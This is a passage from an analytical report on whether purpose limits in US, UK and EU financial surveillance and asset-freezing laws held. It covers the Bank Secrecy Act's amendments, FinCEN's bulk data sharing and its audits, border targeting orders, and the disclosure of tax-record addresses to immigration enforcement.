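# Purpose limits in financial surveillance and asset-freezing laws, and whether they held

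## What purpose limits are and how to judge whether they held

A purpose limit is a legal rule about what a government power, or data the government holds, may be used for. Lawyers call the provision that contains it a purpose-limitation clause. Such clauses are common in financial law. Legislatures have given governments far-reaching powers to collect records of private money and to freeze it, and have usually written down what each power is for. How much those limits bind is partly a historical question, which depends on what officials later did with the records and the freezes, and on who, if anyone, stopped them when they went beyond the text. The evidence here comes from seven laws in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union. Lawmakers considering a proposed emergency power to freeze funds that an AI system controls without human authority would need this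 evidence to decide how to confine that power.

### Why records and freezes invite reuse

The Bank Secrecy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1970, shows how collection works. Banks and other financial institutions must file currency transaction reports (CTRs) on cash transactions above $10,000 and confidential suspicious activity reports (SARs) on transactions they find suspicious. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Institutions filed 4.7 million SARs and 20.5 million CTRs in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

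Many officials can read these filings. For fiscal 2023, FinCEN (2024) counted 472 federal, state and local agencies with access, over 25,000 authorised staff, and more than 2.3 million searches through its own search tool. FinCEN (2025) gave the same rounded number of searches for fiscal 2024. But IRS (2026) reported that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, searched the filings over 3.9 million times in fiscal 2025. The two counts probably measure different things, since this one agency's total is well above FinCEN's total for all agencies a year earlier. A possible reason is bulk access, in which an agency receives a copy of the whole database and searches it on its own systems.

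Records tend to be reused because they last and are easy to search. Most of the work is in writing and filing the report, which the bank does once, and each later search takes almost no effort. A record of who paid whom, with a name and address attached, is as useful to an immigration officer as to a detective on a drug case. The person named in the record usually won't learn that anyone looked at it.

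A freeze is an order that bars dealings with assets without transferring their ownership. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, calls this "blocking". The ban takes effect immediately and covers every kind of dealing, so the owner cannot use the property without OFAC's permission.

Many freezes follow from a designation, an official listing of a person or group whose assets banks must then freeze. CFATF's *What is a Designated Person or Entity* (2021), a guide from the Caribbean's regional body against money laundering, ties the term to the United Nations Security Council's resolutions on terrorism. According to the BVI Financial Services Commission (2021), which regulates finance in the British Virgin Islands, banks check their client databases by the end of the business day on which a name is listed, freeze any matching account, and report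 what they did. Under OFAC's "50 Percent Rule", the freeze also covers a company if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if OFAC has not listed the company.

None of this requires a trial first, and mistakes are corrected afterwards. Under OFAC guidance on mistaken identity, for example, a bank that froze the wrong person's property may release it and file a report. Whatever the original reason for the tool, its speed makes it tempting to an official who wants to stop money moving and would otherwise have to sue or prosecute.

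Misuse of a freezing power is usually easier to discover than misuse of financial records. A person whose assets are frozen finds out when a payment fails, and then has a strong reason to hire a lawyer. Misuse of records can stay hidden until an auditor reads the search logs, if there are any. A short list of known abuses is therefore weaker evidence that the limits held for a database than for a freezing power.

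### Four kinds of limit

The weakest kind of purpose limit is a statement of purpose, which declares why a law exists without forbidding other uses. In the Bank Secrecy Act's statement, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, Congress declares that it wants reports that are "highly useful in" criminal, tax or regulatory investigations, and in intelligence work against terrorism. A court might consult this clause to interpret another provision, but the clause doesn't prohibit officials from using the reports for new purposes.

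A closed list of permitted uses forbids any use not on it. Under section 6103 of the tax code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, federal tax returns "shall be confidential," and no official may disclose them "except as authorized by this title." According to an IRS account of the section's history, the rule dates from 1976, when Congress decided to allow disclosure only in situations it had itself specified. The list is still long. It includes state tax agencies, bankruptcy trustees, and any genuine shareholder with at least 1 percent of a corporation's stock, who may ask in writing to see the corporation's return. The list protects returns because Congress must pass a statute to add anyone else to it.

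The strictest kind of purpose limit is an exclusive-purpose clause, which forbids use for any purpose other than the one named. The European Union and the United States included one in their 2010 agreement on the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, under which the US Treasury obtains international payment messages stored in Europe. Under the text in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010), the Treasury receives the data for the "exclusive purpose" of preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting terrorism and its financing. In its brochure *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury accepts that this rules out searches about any other crime and even about weapons proliferation. The US emergency economic powers act, in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*,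 also has a clause banning use for "any other purpose". How much such a clause restricts officials depends on how narrowly it defines the purpose. The 2010 agreement defines terrorist conduct over several paragraphs, but a clause that named "national security" as the exclusive purpose without defining it would rule out very little.

A limit on means restricts which actions or property a power covers, whatever the purpose. Under the same agreement, the payment data "shall not be interconnected with any other database", and the Treasury may not run data mining or automated profiling on them. An auditor can test these rules by inspecting the system, without having to work out what an analyst was trying to achieve. Freezing laws more often restrict who can be targeted. Under Britain's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, a freezing order may cut off funds only to people the British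 Treasury reasonably believes are responsible for a harmful act, or have helped or are likely to help those responsible.

### Triggers and sunset clauses

Two other kinds of provision often accompany a purpose limit, and their effects are easily mistaken for the limit's. One is a trigger, a finding or event that must exist before officials can use a power. The British act of 2001 has a two-part trigger. The Treasury must reasonably believe that someone has acted or is likely to act to the detriment of the UK economy, or in a way that threatens the life or property of UK nationals or residents. That someone must also be a foreign government or a resident of a foreign country. A trigger can also apply to a single search. Under the EU-US agreement, an analyst must have existing information that gives reason to connect the subject with terrorism before running a query.

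A purpose limit restricts the reasons for which an official may use a power, whereas a trigger requires only that certain facts exist first. If a statute has only a trigger, an official may be free to use the power partly for some other purpose once those facts exist.

A sunset clause ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. A British freezing order lapses after 28 days, not counting dissolutions and longer adjournments, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Even if approved, it lapses after two years. Renewal is the weak point because the act expressly lets the Treasury make a new order after Parliament has let the old one lapse. The clause therefore requires a new decision, which may be the same as the old one.

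When a sunset clause ends the power to collect records, the files already collected remain. Only a duty to delete them has the same effect as the end of a freeze. The EU-US agreement requires the Treasury to delete, within five years of receipt, any data that no search has extracted. The Treasury may keep leads that analysts have extracted for as long as they are needed for a particular investigation or prosecution.

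### Five ways a purpose loses its hold

Some laws were worded broadly from the start. A companion clause to the Bank Secrecy Act, elsewhere in the U.S. Code, covers records with a high degree of usefulness in "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings", which include most of the work of prosecutors and regulators. Someone who thinks of the act as a law against drug money may be surprised to see its reports used in an unrelated fraud case, but that surprise comes from the act's reputation rather than its wording. A law's title can also mislead. The government's notes to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* describe its freezing power, without mentioning terrorism, as a response to harm to the economy or threats to life and property.

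In other cases the legislature amended the law. In October 2001 Congress added intelligence and counterintelligence work against international terrorism to the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the change also applied to reports filed before that date. A bank's 1995 report of a customer's cash deposit could therefore be used for intelligence analysis six years later. Congress dropped the word "international" when it rewrote the clause in 2021.

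Officials or courts may also read the text broadly. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the emergency economic powers act, although no president had used it for tariffs in its half century. The government argued that the act's power to "regulate" importation included tariffs. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise them. The dispute concerned a limit on means, since the act lists the actions a president may take and tariffs are not among them. A broad reading can also remain in effect for some time before a court rules on it, as these tariffs did for about a year.

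A purpose limit that binds the agency that collected a record may not bind an agency that receives it, unless the law extends the limit to recipients. Some parts of Section 6103 do this. For example, a person who receives tax information with the taxpayer's consent may use it only for the purpose the taxpayer agreed to. The EU-US agreement has a similar rule for leads that the US Treasury passes on. European authorities and governments had received more than 160,930 of these leads by the end of 2022. Even with such rules, each new recipient has to comply, and the original overseers often cannot check whether it does.

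Finally, officials may break the rule. "Function creep", the common term for this gradual drift, covers all five routes without distinguishing between them.

### A test in four parts

Whether a limit held is a question that can be put to any of these laws in the same form:

1. What did the text allow at the time of the use?
2. What did officials actually do?
3. Who was in a position to check?
4. What remedy followed?

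The words "at the time" matter because the legal texts change, and a use that was unlawful one year may be routine the next. Checking is a separate test because it determines how much weight to give an absence of reported violations. Under the EU-US agreement, the EU police agency Europol must verify each request for data before the provider hands anything over, and independent overseers can block individual searches. If people with that access report no violations, that is some evidence that the limit held. If nobody outside the agency sees the searches, the lack of reports is hardly evidence. As for remedies, a ruling that releases frozen money while the owner still needs it is more useful than a declaration years later, but neither can erase what the agency's staff have already learned from the data.

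This report counts a use as a breach only if a court, an auditor or the agency itself has found that it was one. This standard will undercount breaches, since critics allege many more and some of them are surely right. Without it, however, we would be deciding disputed questions of statutory interpretation by the strength of the press coverage. The same conduct can be a broad reading of the law at one date and a breach at a later one, so we treat a reading as a contested interpretation until a competent body rejects it.

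Lawful amendments should be counted separately from both breaches and limits that held. It may make little difference to the customer with the 1995 deposit whether Congress changed the rule or an analyst ignored it, but the difference is large for anyone drafting a new power. When Congress widened the Bank Secrecy Act, it had to vote, and the new wording and its date are on the public record. No court could offer the customer a remedy under the old clause, because nobody had broken it. Counting amendments as breaches would make purpose limits look useless against disobedient officials, which may be untrue, while counting them as successes would hide how little such limits can do against a later legislature. Logs, outside auditors and access to a court help against disobedience. Early deletion of the data probably does more when a legislature changes the purpose, since records that no longer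 exist can't be put to a new use.

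## Bank Secrecy Act reports: from tax evasion and organised crime to immigration

The Bank Secrecy Act has had a statement of purpose since 1970, and Congress has widened it twice. Treasury officials also opened the reports to more agencies, left a cash threshold unchanged while prices rose, and asked banks to look for new kinds of conduct, all without a vote in Congress. Auditors and judges have since criticised how the Treasury collects and shares the reports, but over missing paperwork and excessive demands on businesses rather than forbidden purposes. The statement of purpose is so broad that officials have had little need to go beyond it.

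### The purpose clause and its amendments

In the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Congress declared that it wanted records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings." The Supreme Court quoted those words when it upheld the act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to the opinion, Congress was worried that some of the larger banks had stopped photocopying their customers' cheques, which made payments harder to trace, and that Americans were using banks in countries with strict secrecy laws to evade taxes and break other laws. Congressman Patman, the act's author in the House, gave the example of a man with a criminal reputation who has an account but never makes the deposits or withdrawals himself. Senator Proxmire, who wrote the Senate version, spoke of reducing white-collar crime.

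Legislators therefore had tax evaders and gangsters in mind, but the clause they passed mentions neither. Its only test is usefulness to an investigator. Justice William Douglas attacked that test in his dissent in *Shultz*, writing that reports from every bookstore, hardware store and drugstore would also be "highly useful to governmental espionage" and might help criminal investigations. He had a point, since it is hard to think of a record about a person that could never help an investigator.

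Congress first amended the purpose clause in October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, to add intelligence work against international terrorism. It put the new words at the end of the clause (U.S. Code 2011) and kept the 1970 wording in front of them, as the U.S. Code's *Declaration of purpose* shows in the version that was law in January 2002. Congress made a parallel change to the half of the act that covers the records banks keep in their own files. Its stated reason, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act*, was that such records might also be highly useful for intelligence work, given the threat to the country since the attacks.

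This was a bigger change than adding one more crime to a list. An investigation or proceeding usually has a subject and eventually ends, whereas intelligence analysis need not have a subject or an end. An analyst who looks for patterns across millions of reports, before anyone is under suspicion, would have had trouble justifying that work under the 1970 clause. The analyst can justify it with little trouble under the 2001 clause, provided the aim is to protect against terrorism.

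The second amendment was a complete replacement. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, repealed the old clause and put a five-part one in its place. The first part of the clause, now in the U.S. Code, keeps the earlier uses and adds "risk assessments" to them. The other four are new:

- preventing money laundering and terrorist financing through programmes that banks themselves run
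- tracking money that comes from crime or is meant to promote crime or terrorism
- assessing the risks of laundering, terrorist finance, tax evasion and fraud, in order to protect the financial system and "safeguard the national security of the United States"
- setting up frameworks for sharing information among banks, their regulators, the Treasury and law enforcement

The last item is unusual because Congress made sharing the reports, previously a way for officials to catch criminals, one of the act's own aims. An official accused of sharing too widely can cite that aim in defence, though the clause ties sharing to finding and stopping money launderers and people who finance terrorists. Neither amendment mentions immigration.

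### How a report reaches an outside agency

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) describes how FinCEN collects and stores reports. Banks, other businesses and some individuals send it about 88,000 records a day. Several cash transactions on one day count together towards the $10,000 that triggers a currency transaction report (CTR). The threshold for a suspicious activity report (SAR) is $5,000 at a bank and $2,000 at a money services business, such as a firm that transmits money or cashes cheques. FinCEN stores all these records in one database, which users search by name or another personal identifier.

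An outside agency that wants access writes to FinCEN and explains how the reports would help its mission. FinCEN staff are supposed to judge whether the agency's need is sufficient, using a form called a decision matrix. The two sides then sign a memorandum of understanding, which covers terms including limits on searches, record-keeping and FinCEN's right to inspect. A coordinator inside the agency decides which employees get accounts, and those employees search the database from their own offices without FinCEN approving each search.

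FinCEN is even less involved when an agency has bulk access, because the agency holds its own copy of the data. To get this access, an agency must show why the ordinary search tool cannot meet its needs. Once FinCEN agrees, the agency typically downloads its copy as an encrypted file, although two agencies received theirs on hard drives. The agencies with this access have missions such as counterterrorism, drug enforcement and border security, and they can build their own software to analyse the data. FinCEN has since renamed the arrangement "Agency Integrated Access".

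The rules of the early 1970s were much tighter. Banks sent their currency reports to the Internal Revenue Service. A Treasury regulation, which the Supreme Court quoted in a footnote to *Shultz*, allowed the Treasury to pass a report to another agency only if the head of that agency asked in writing. The request had to specify the information wanted, why the agency needed it, and the criminal, tax or regulatory investigation it was for. From January 1973 the receiving agency also had to keep the information confidential and could disclose it only for official purposes connected with that investigation.

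This was a real purpose limit, because it tied each disclosure to a particular case. But the act left the terms of sharing to Treasury regulations, so the Treasury could loosen them without going back to Congress. FinCEN signed its first bulk agreements in 2005. A copy of the whole database could not have met the old test, because nearly all the reports in it are unrelated to any one investigation.

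### How a fixed threshold widened collection

Regulations also set the amount of cash that triggers a report. The act lets the Treasury decide which currency transactions banks must report, and the Treasury chose those above $10,000. According to another footnote in *Shultz*, Treasury rules from before the act already covered cash transactions of $10,000 or more, as well as transactions of $1,000 or more in notes of $50 and up. In 1952 the Treasury raised the $1,000 threshold to $2,500, in notes of $100 and up, but kept the $10,000 one.

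The reporting threshold has stayed at $10,000 since it was set. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Anthony (2026), a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, traced the figure to 1945 and put it at around $180,000 in today's money. He added that $10,000 would have bought two new Corvettes in 1970. Today it might buy one used car, so a customer who pays cash for a used car may now generate a report that the same purchase would not have generated in 1970. Inflation brings more transactions over the threshold every year without any action by Congress or the Treasury.

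Anthony also told the subcommittee that the 1970 act codified the threshold. The Court's account contradicts him. The threshold is in the regulations, so the Treasury can raise or lower it without new legislation.

Customers cannot escape reporting by keeping their transactions below the threshold. Doing so to avoid a CTR is illegal, and banks report deposits that look like such an attempt as suspicious activity. Anthony lists transactions below the threshold among the most common reasons for filing a SAR. A statement of purpose does not prevent this growth in reporting, because the reports still serve the original purpose and the clause does not cap how many the government may collect. The threshold did limit how the government could pursue that purpose, but it has lost most of its real value because the dollar amount has not changed.

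### *Shultz*, *Miller* and the Right to Financial Privacy Act

The challengers in *Shultz*, who sued in June 1972, included several bank customers, a bank, the California Bankers Association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They mainly argued that the act violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. A panel of three federal judges agreed in part. They upheld the duties to keep records and report foreign transactions, but struck down the domestic reporting requirement. They reasoned that the act, read as broadly as possible, would let the Treasury demand details of almost every transaction in the country, including personal cheques.

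The Supreme Court reversed that last part by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the panel should have examined the reports the Treasury had required, rather than those it could have required. The regulations covered only "abnormally large transactions in currency", and the Court found them reasonable as applied to banks.

*Shultz* is a narrower precedent than its reputation suggests. The Court did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights. None of the customers who sued had claimed making a cash transaction above $10,000, so none had standing to object. The ACLU feared that its bank records could reveal its members, but the Court called this claim premature because the government had not asked for those records. The rules under review did not cover suspicious activity reports.

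Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, voted with the majority but wrote separately to limit his agreement. "A significant extension" of the reporting rules, he warned, "would pose substantial and difficult constitutional questions for me." Financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. He thought the potential for abuse was especially acute where officials can read such information without going to a judge, because the balance between society and the individual then depends on "unreviewed executive discretion". If both men had voted the other way, the Court would have ruled against the domestic reports by five to four. But a concurring opinion is not binding, so the Treasury was free to treat the warning as advice.

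The majority had relied on a distinction between reports, which banks send to the government, and records, which stay at the bank. Access to the records was to be "controlled by existing legal process", such as a subpoena. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), prosecutors in a liquor-tax case had subpoenaed a man's cheques and other records from two banks, which had kept them to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. He argued that the subpoenas were defective. An appeals court held that using a defective subpoena to obtain such records violated his Fourth Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court reversed. According to *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the justices found that bank customers had no legal right to privacy in financial information held by institutions. Customers therefore could not use the Constitution to enforce the legal process that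 had reassured the Court in 1974.

Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The Act generally bars government authorities from obtaining a customer's records from a financial institution unless they reasonably describe the records and use one of the methods the Act lists, such as getting the customer's consent. According to EPIC, a federal agency must generally notify the customer and allow time to object before the bank hands over the records.

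An exception in the Right to Financial Privacy Act removes most of the act's protection from Bank Secrecy Act reports. In the text that the Census Bureau reproduces, nothing in the act "shall authorize the withholding" of information that a federal statute or rule requires an institution to report. *Required Report Exception*, the Justice Department's guidance for its own lawyers, treats the Bank Secrecy Act's reports on cash and international transactions as entirely outside the privacy act. An agent who wants a customer's bank statement therefore has to follow the privacy act's procedure, while a report about a large cash deposit on that same statement goes to the government automatically.

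The exception also matters when information moves between agencies. If an agency passes on records it obtained under the privacy act, the customer normally receives a notice. Under the wording set out in the U.S. Code (2023), the notice gives the purpose of the transfer and tells customers that they may have legal rights if they believe the transfer did not further "a legitimate law enforcement inquiry". A court can delay the notice, but the agency must still send it. The customer therefore has a chance to challenge the purpose. Someone whose CTR moves from FinCEN to another agency has no equivalent right under the privacy act.

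### What the inspector general found

Customers can't check how reports about them are used, so any check on purpose has to come from inside the government. The inspector general's office, which audits the Treasury independently, published the third of four planned audit reports in February 2026. The first two, in 2023 and 2024, covered the retention of Bank Secrecy Act reports and individual accounts on FinCEN's search portal. The third covered bulk access, public notice and the agreements with outside agencies.

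Most of the audit's figures on access date from 2019, although its fieldwork ran from June 2019 to April 2024. About 450 agencies then had direct access, with 14,000 users outside FinCEN. Eleven agencies with bulk access had opened their copies to about 35,000 more people, so most outside users were using databases that FinCEN did not run. FinCEN's more recent count of over 25,000 authorised staff suggests that access has grown since, although it may not cover the same group.

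The auditors could not find out why FinCEN began offering bulk access, because it had no record of the decision. Current staff attributed the gap to earlier leaders. FinCEN also had not documented its review of any agency's request. Its own policy required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years. Staff said they had begun sending questionnaires for this in 2019, but the auditors examined nine agencies' answers and found no evidence that anyone had used them in an evaluation.

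Agreements were also missing or out of date. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, had bulk access for more than ten years without signing one. FinCEN switched the access off in 2022. Under the "platform program", a separate group of 11 agencies sent staff to search on computers at FinCEN's offices, and none had an agreement for it. FinCEN had never updated an agreement after signing it. In 2019 agencies were still relying on 32 agreements from before 2001, which predated the intelligence purpose that Congress added in October 2001. FinCEN also gave the auditors four conflicting lists of the agencies with access. One listed 13 agencies with bulk access and another listed 14, but the real number was 11.

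The auditors checked the paperwork for 62 of the 469 agencies that FinCEN said had agreements. The sample was not random, so the results cannot be projected to the rest. Among the 53 agencies with direct access, FinCEN's files lacked the request letter in 21 cases and the decision matrix in 45. Staff use the matrix to weigh an agency's need against the purposes of the act, and without it no one can tell whether they did so. For agencies with bulk agreements, seven of eight request letters were missing.

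The auditors found that FinCEN had not given proper notice under the Privacy Act of 1974, a general law on the personal records that federal agencies hold. The Act allows an agency to disclose records for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, and requires the agency to describe these uses in a public notice. FinCEN's notice, which dates from 2014, does not mention bulk access. Officials told the auditors that two broad entries covered it, both limited to information relevant to the recipient's work. The auditors replied that not all of a bulk copy would be relevant, and they concluded that the notice was too vague for the public to understand or comment on. They did not rule that the transfers themselves were incompatible with the purpose of collection, though their reasoning suggests that they were.

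These audit findings concern breaches of access and documentation rules, not misuse. The auditors did not examine what the 35,000 bulk users searched for or whether the right people had accounts. FinCEN kept no list of those users and relied entirely on the receiving agencies to manage them, so the lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that none occurred.

FinCEN accepted all 14 recommendations. It told the auditors that it had closed the platform program, renewed more than 70 percent of its agreements and begun to assess each new bulk agreement individually, with a reassessment every five years. The auditors have not verified these claims. They also wanted an assessment of whether to offer bulk access at all, which reviewing one agency at a time does not provide.

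The fourth report is supposed to cover how FinCEN monitors the use of the data, which is the topic most relevant to purpose limits. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers the six months to the end of March 2026, describes the third report but not the fourth. The auditors began work in June 2019 and, nearly seven years later, had still not reported on what officials do with the information.

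### Border cash, benefits fraud and unlawful work

FinCEN has directed the reporting system at new subjects. Geographic targeting orders let it temporarily impose extra reporting duties on businesses in a particular area. In March 2025 it used one to cut the cash reporting threshold from $10,000 to $200 for money services businesses in parts of the southwest border region. At that level, a worker could be reported for cashing part of a week's wages. Anthony cites one small business that expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000.

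Businesses sued, and a federal court in Texas issued an injunction that suspended the order until both sides could argue the case. According to Anthony, the judge called the order unreasonable and wrote that it "likely violates the Fourth Amendment". A court in California issued a similar injunction. In September 2025 FinCEN issued a modified order that set the threshold at $1,000 and expanded the area to 126 zip codes in Arizona, California and Texas, where 3.2 million people live. Andrea Gacki, FinCEN's director, said the reports would continue to help law enforcement investigate "powerful illicit networks" along the border. Anthony, who opposes the orders, notes that a few days later Gacki could not tell Congress how many criminals they had caught.

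The injunctions were interim decisions, so they do not establish that the first order was unlawful. They also had little to do with purpose. Tracing criminal cash across a border is close to what Congress had in mind in 1970. The Texas judge objected to the scale of the demand, which is closer to Powell's concern about a significant extension of the rules. The challengers were probably helped by being businesses, because they received the order directly and could calculate what it would cost them. The customers in *Shultz* had failed because they could not show that the rule affected them. After the court victory over the $200 threshold, FinCEN issued another order with a different threshold and a larger area.

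FinCEN has also targeted fraud against public benefit programmes. Mondaq's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement*, an article for corporate clients, describes several FinCEN initiatives against this fraud and related money laundering in Minnesota, involving both banks and money services businesses. It also describes a late December 2025 operation against money services businesses along the southwest border, which FinCEN called the first of its kind because it used data analysis to choose targets. Benefits fraud is a crime, so the clause always covered investigations of it, but FinCEN now uses the system more intensively in particular places.

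Immigration came next, in May 2026, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14406, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*. In June FinCEN and three federal banking regulators followed it with a joint advisory to banks on the unlawful employment of immigrants. FinCEN uses such advisories to describe a pattern of conduct and ask banks to watch for and report it, but they do not change the law.

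The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity* describes the advisory's main scheme. A labour broker forms a shell company and opens a bank account for it, perhaps with a foreign passport. Employers in industries such as construction or farming write cheques to the company for services it does not provide. The broker uses the money to pay the workers' wages through cash couriers, cheques or payment apps, and nobody withholds payroll tax. Some workers also use stolen Social Security numbers to get hired. According to the Treasury, banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to these payroll schemes in 2025, and one scheme run by two people cost the country over $38 million.

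On this account, the advisory involves no new purpose. Payroll tax fraud and identity theft are crimes whoever commits them, and the 1970 clause names both criminal and tax investigations. The Treasury adds that unlawfully earned wages can help finance transnational criminal groups, some of which the government has designated as terrorist organisations, so the later purposes would apply too. The argument about tax and identity theft is strong, because a bank that sees a shell company convert cheques into untaxed cash wages would have good reason to file a SAR without any advisory.

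Other parts of the advisory are harder to explain as tax enforcement. FinCEN encourages banks to consider whether a customer's use of an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number is a relevant risk factor, in light of everything else they know. The tax agency issues these numbers to people who have to file returns but cannot get a Social Security number. Having one is not a crime and may be a sign that the holder is trying to pay tax. FinCEN also encourages banks and the public to send tips about employers of unauthorised workers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. It asks banks to put a particular code in each SAR connected with the advisory, which makes these reports easy to find, including for an agency that has its own copy of the database.

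ICE did not need new permission to read the reports. The inspector general's auditors interviewed its staff as users of the data, among those of other agencies. ICE also investigates smuggling and financial crime, so its access alone is weak evidence that the reports are used for deportation. But a SAR about a broker may also identify the workers he paid. Using it to prosecute the broker is plainly a criminal investigation, but using it to find and deport a worker is harder to classify, because deportation is a civil process. Whether deportation is one of the "regulatory" proceedings in the purpose clause is arguable. The answer may not matter much, since the clause only states a purpose. Immigration officials who want tax returns, by contrast, are limited to a closed list of permitted disclosures, which a court can enforce.

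### The dispute over usefulness

Congress chose usefulness as the test, so defenders and critics of the system argue mostly about how useful the reports are. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most federal investigators it surveyed used the reports in their work. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026), the tax agency's criminal investigators checked 94 percent of their cases against the data in the previous year. A main subject was connected to a suspicious activity report in nearly 80 percent of investigations, and to a currency transaction report in nearly 67 percent.

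Anthony describes the same investigators very differently. He told the subcommittee that financial institutions spend an estimated $59 billion a year on compliance and file 28.7 million reports, but that the reports prompted only 275 of the tax agency's criminal investigations. He also points out that terrorism, the reason for the 2001 amendment, accounts for 0.013 percent of SARs. He sees the act's history as one of "ever-moving goalposts", from tax evasion to drugs to terrorism and now to fraud and immigration.

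The two sets of numbers are compatible. Investigators look up nearly everyone they investigate, but they seldom open a case because of a report. Anthony's ratio understates the reports' usefulness because it compares reports from the whole country with new cases at a single agency. The tax agency's percentages overstate it, since a suspect's name can appear in a CTR that contributed nothing to the case. The terrorism figure counts the reasons banks gave for filing, so it can miss reports filed for other reasons that lead an analyst to a terrorist's money. Still, if the database is mainly useful for looking people up, it is a general reference file on bank customers, and almost any agency interested in a person could find a use for it.

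Better evidence should exist, because section 6201 of the 2020 act requires the Attorney General to report to the Treasury every year on how agencies use the data, including how often it leads to subpoenas, arrests and convictions. The first report was due by January 2022. Anthony testified in May 2026 that the reports had still not appeared, although members of both parties had asked about them and an acting director of FinCEN had promised them by the end of 2022. He blames FinCEN, but the statute gives the duty to the Attorney General. The reports must also cover actions that homeland security agencies, including ICE, take based on the data, so they could give the first official indication of how often a bank's filing leads to immigration enforcement.

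## Tax records: section 6103 and the transfer of addresses to immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could already read Bank Secrecy Act reports, but when it sought home addresses from tax returns in 2025, it had to qualify for an exception in section 6103 of the tax code. The IRS sent ICE about 47,000 addresses before a judge stopped it, and the judge later found that about 42,695 of those disclosures had broken the law. Plaintiffs outside the government were able to enforce a detailed limit in court, but by then ICE already had the addresses.

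### Why Congress rewrote the section in 1976

Until 1976 other agencies could get tax records easily. In a brief opposing the address sharing, 115 Members of Congress (2026) quoted Lowell Weicker, a senator at the time, who called the IRS a "lending library" for the rest of the government. They also cited a 1976 Senate report, which found that the IRS gave out roughly 80 million transcripts a year. According to the report, the IRS probably had more information about people than any other agency, so nearly every agency that wanted such information went to the IRS.

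The Watergate scandal showed how a White House could misuse access to tax records. Judge Edwards (2026) wrote in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that after the White House tried to harass people on its "enemies list", Congress set out to regulate the disclosure of tax information "in minute detail".

Congress also had a practical reason to protect tax records, because the US tax system relies on people to report their own income, and they are more likely to do so if they trust the IRS to keep it private. This applies to immigrants without permission to work, who also owe tax on their earnings. When the IRS introduced Individual Taxpayer Identification Numbers in 1996, it said they were for tax use only. People with these numbers filed about 3.8 million returns for 2022, which brought in $17.3 billion in tax.

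Section 6103's confidentiality rule binds every current and former federal employee and many of the outsiders who receive tax records. The exceptions are in subsections (c) to (o), and Congress has added to them over the years. For example, when the Department of Education wanted tax data to help with student aid applications, the Treasury replied that it needed authority from Congress. Congress then passed an exception for student aid, although it had not needed to vote on FinCEN's bulk access.

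The tax code backs the rule with penalties. The Internal Revenue Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes it unlawful for current or former federal employees to disclose tax information without authority. Wilful disclosure can lead to a fine or prison, and the taxpayer can sue for damages.

### How section 6103(i)(2) works

An investigator needs a court order to get a suspect's tax return for a case unrelated to tax. Under section 6103(i)(1), the judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime and that the return may be relevant to it. The investigator must seek the return only for use in a federal criminal case and have no other reasonable way to get the information.

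Section 6103(i)(2) requires no judge, but it covers less. It applies to "return information other than taxpayer return information", which roughly means information that the IRS got from someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer's report of wages. The text in the U.S. Code sets out a procedure:

1. The head of an agency, its inspector general or one of several listed Justice Department officials makes a written request.
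2. The request gives the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the legal authority for the investigation, and the "specific reason or reasons" why the information is or may be relevant.
3. If the request meets these requirements, the IRS must disclose the information.
4. The information may go only to employees who are "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal investigation or the resulting proceedings, and "solely" for their use in that work.

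Finally, an exclusive-purpose clause allows ICE to use the information it receives only to investigate or prosecute a crime, not to carry out a deportation, which is a civil matter.

Taxpayers write their own addresses on their returns, so an address would normally count as taxpayer return information, which an agency can't get without a court order. In 1978 Congress excluded a taxpayer's identity from that category for the purposes of section 6103(i)(2), and the tax code's definition of identity includes the mailing address. A Senate report from that year explained that the IRS would otherwise have had trouble telling an investigator whose records it was sending.

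The law was less clear about whether an agency could ask for only an address. The request must already contain an address, which suggests that Congress expected investigators to know where the person lived and to want something more. IRS staff read the law for years as barring requests for addresses alone, and their manual still said in April 2025 that such requests were invalid. Congress had also written a separate exception for locating fugitives, section 6103(i)(5), which requires a court order and an arrest warrant for a federal felony.

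### Earlier requests for addresses

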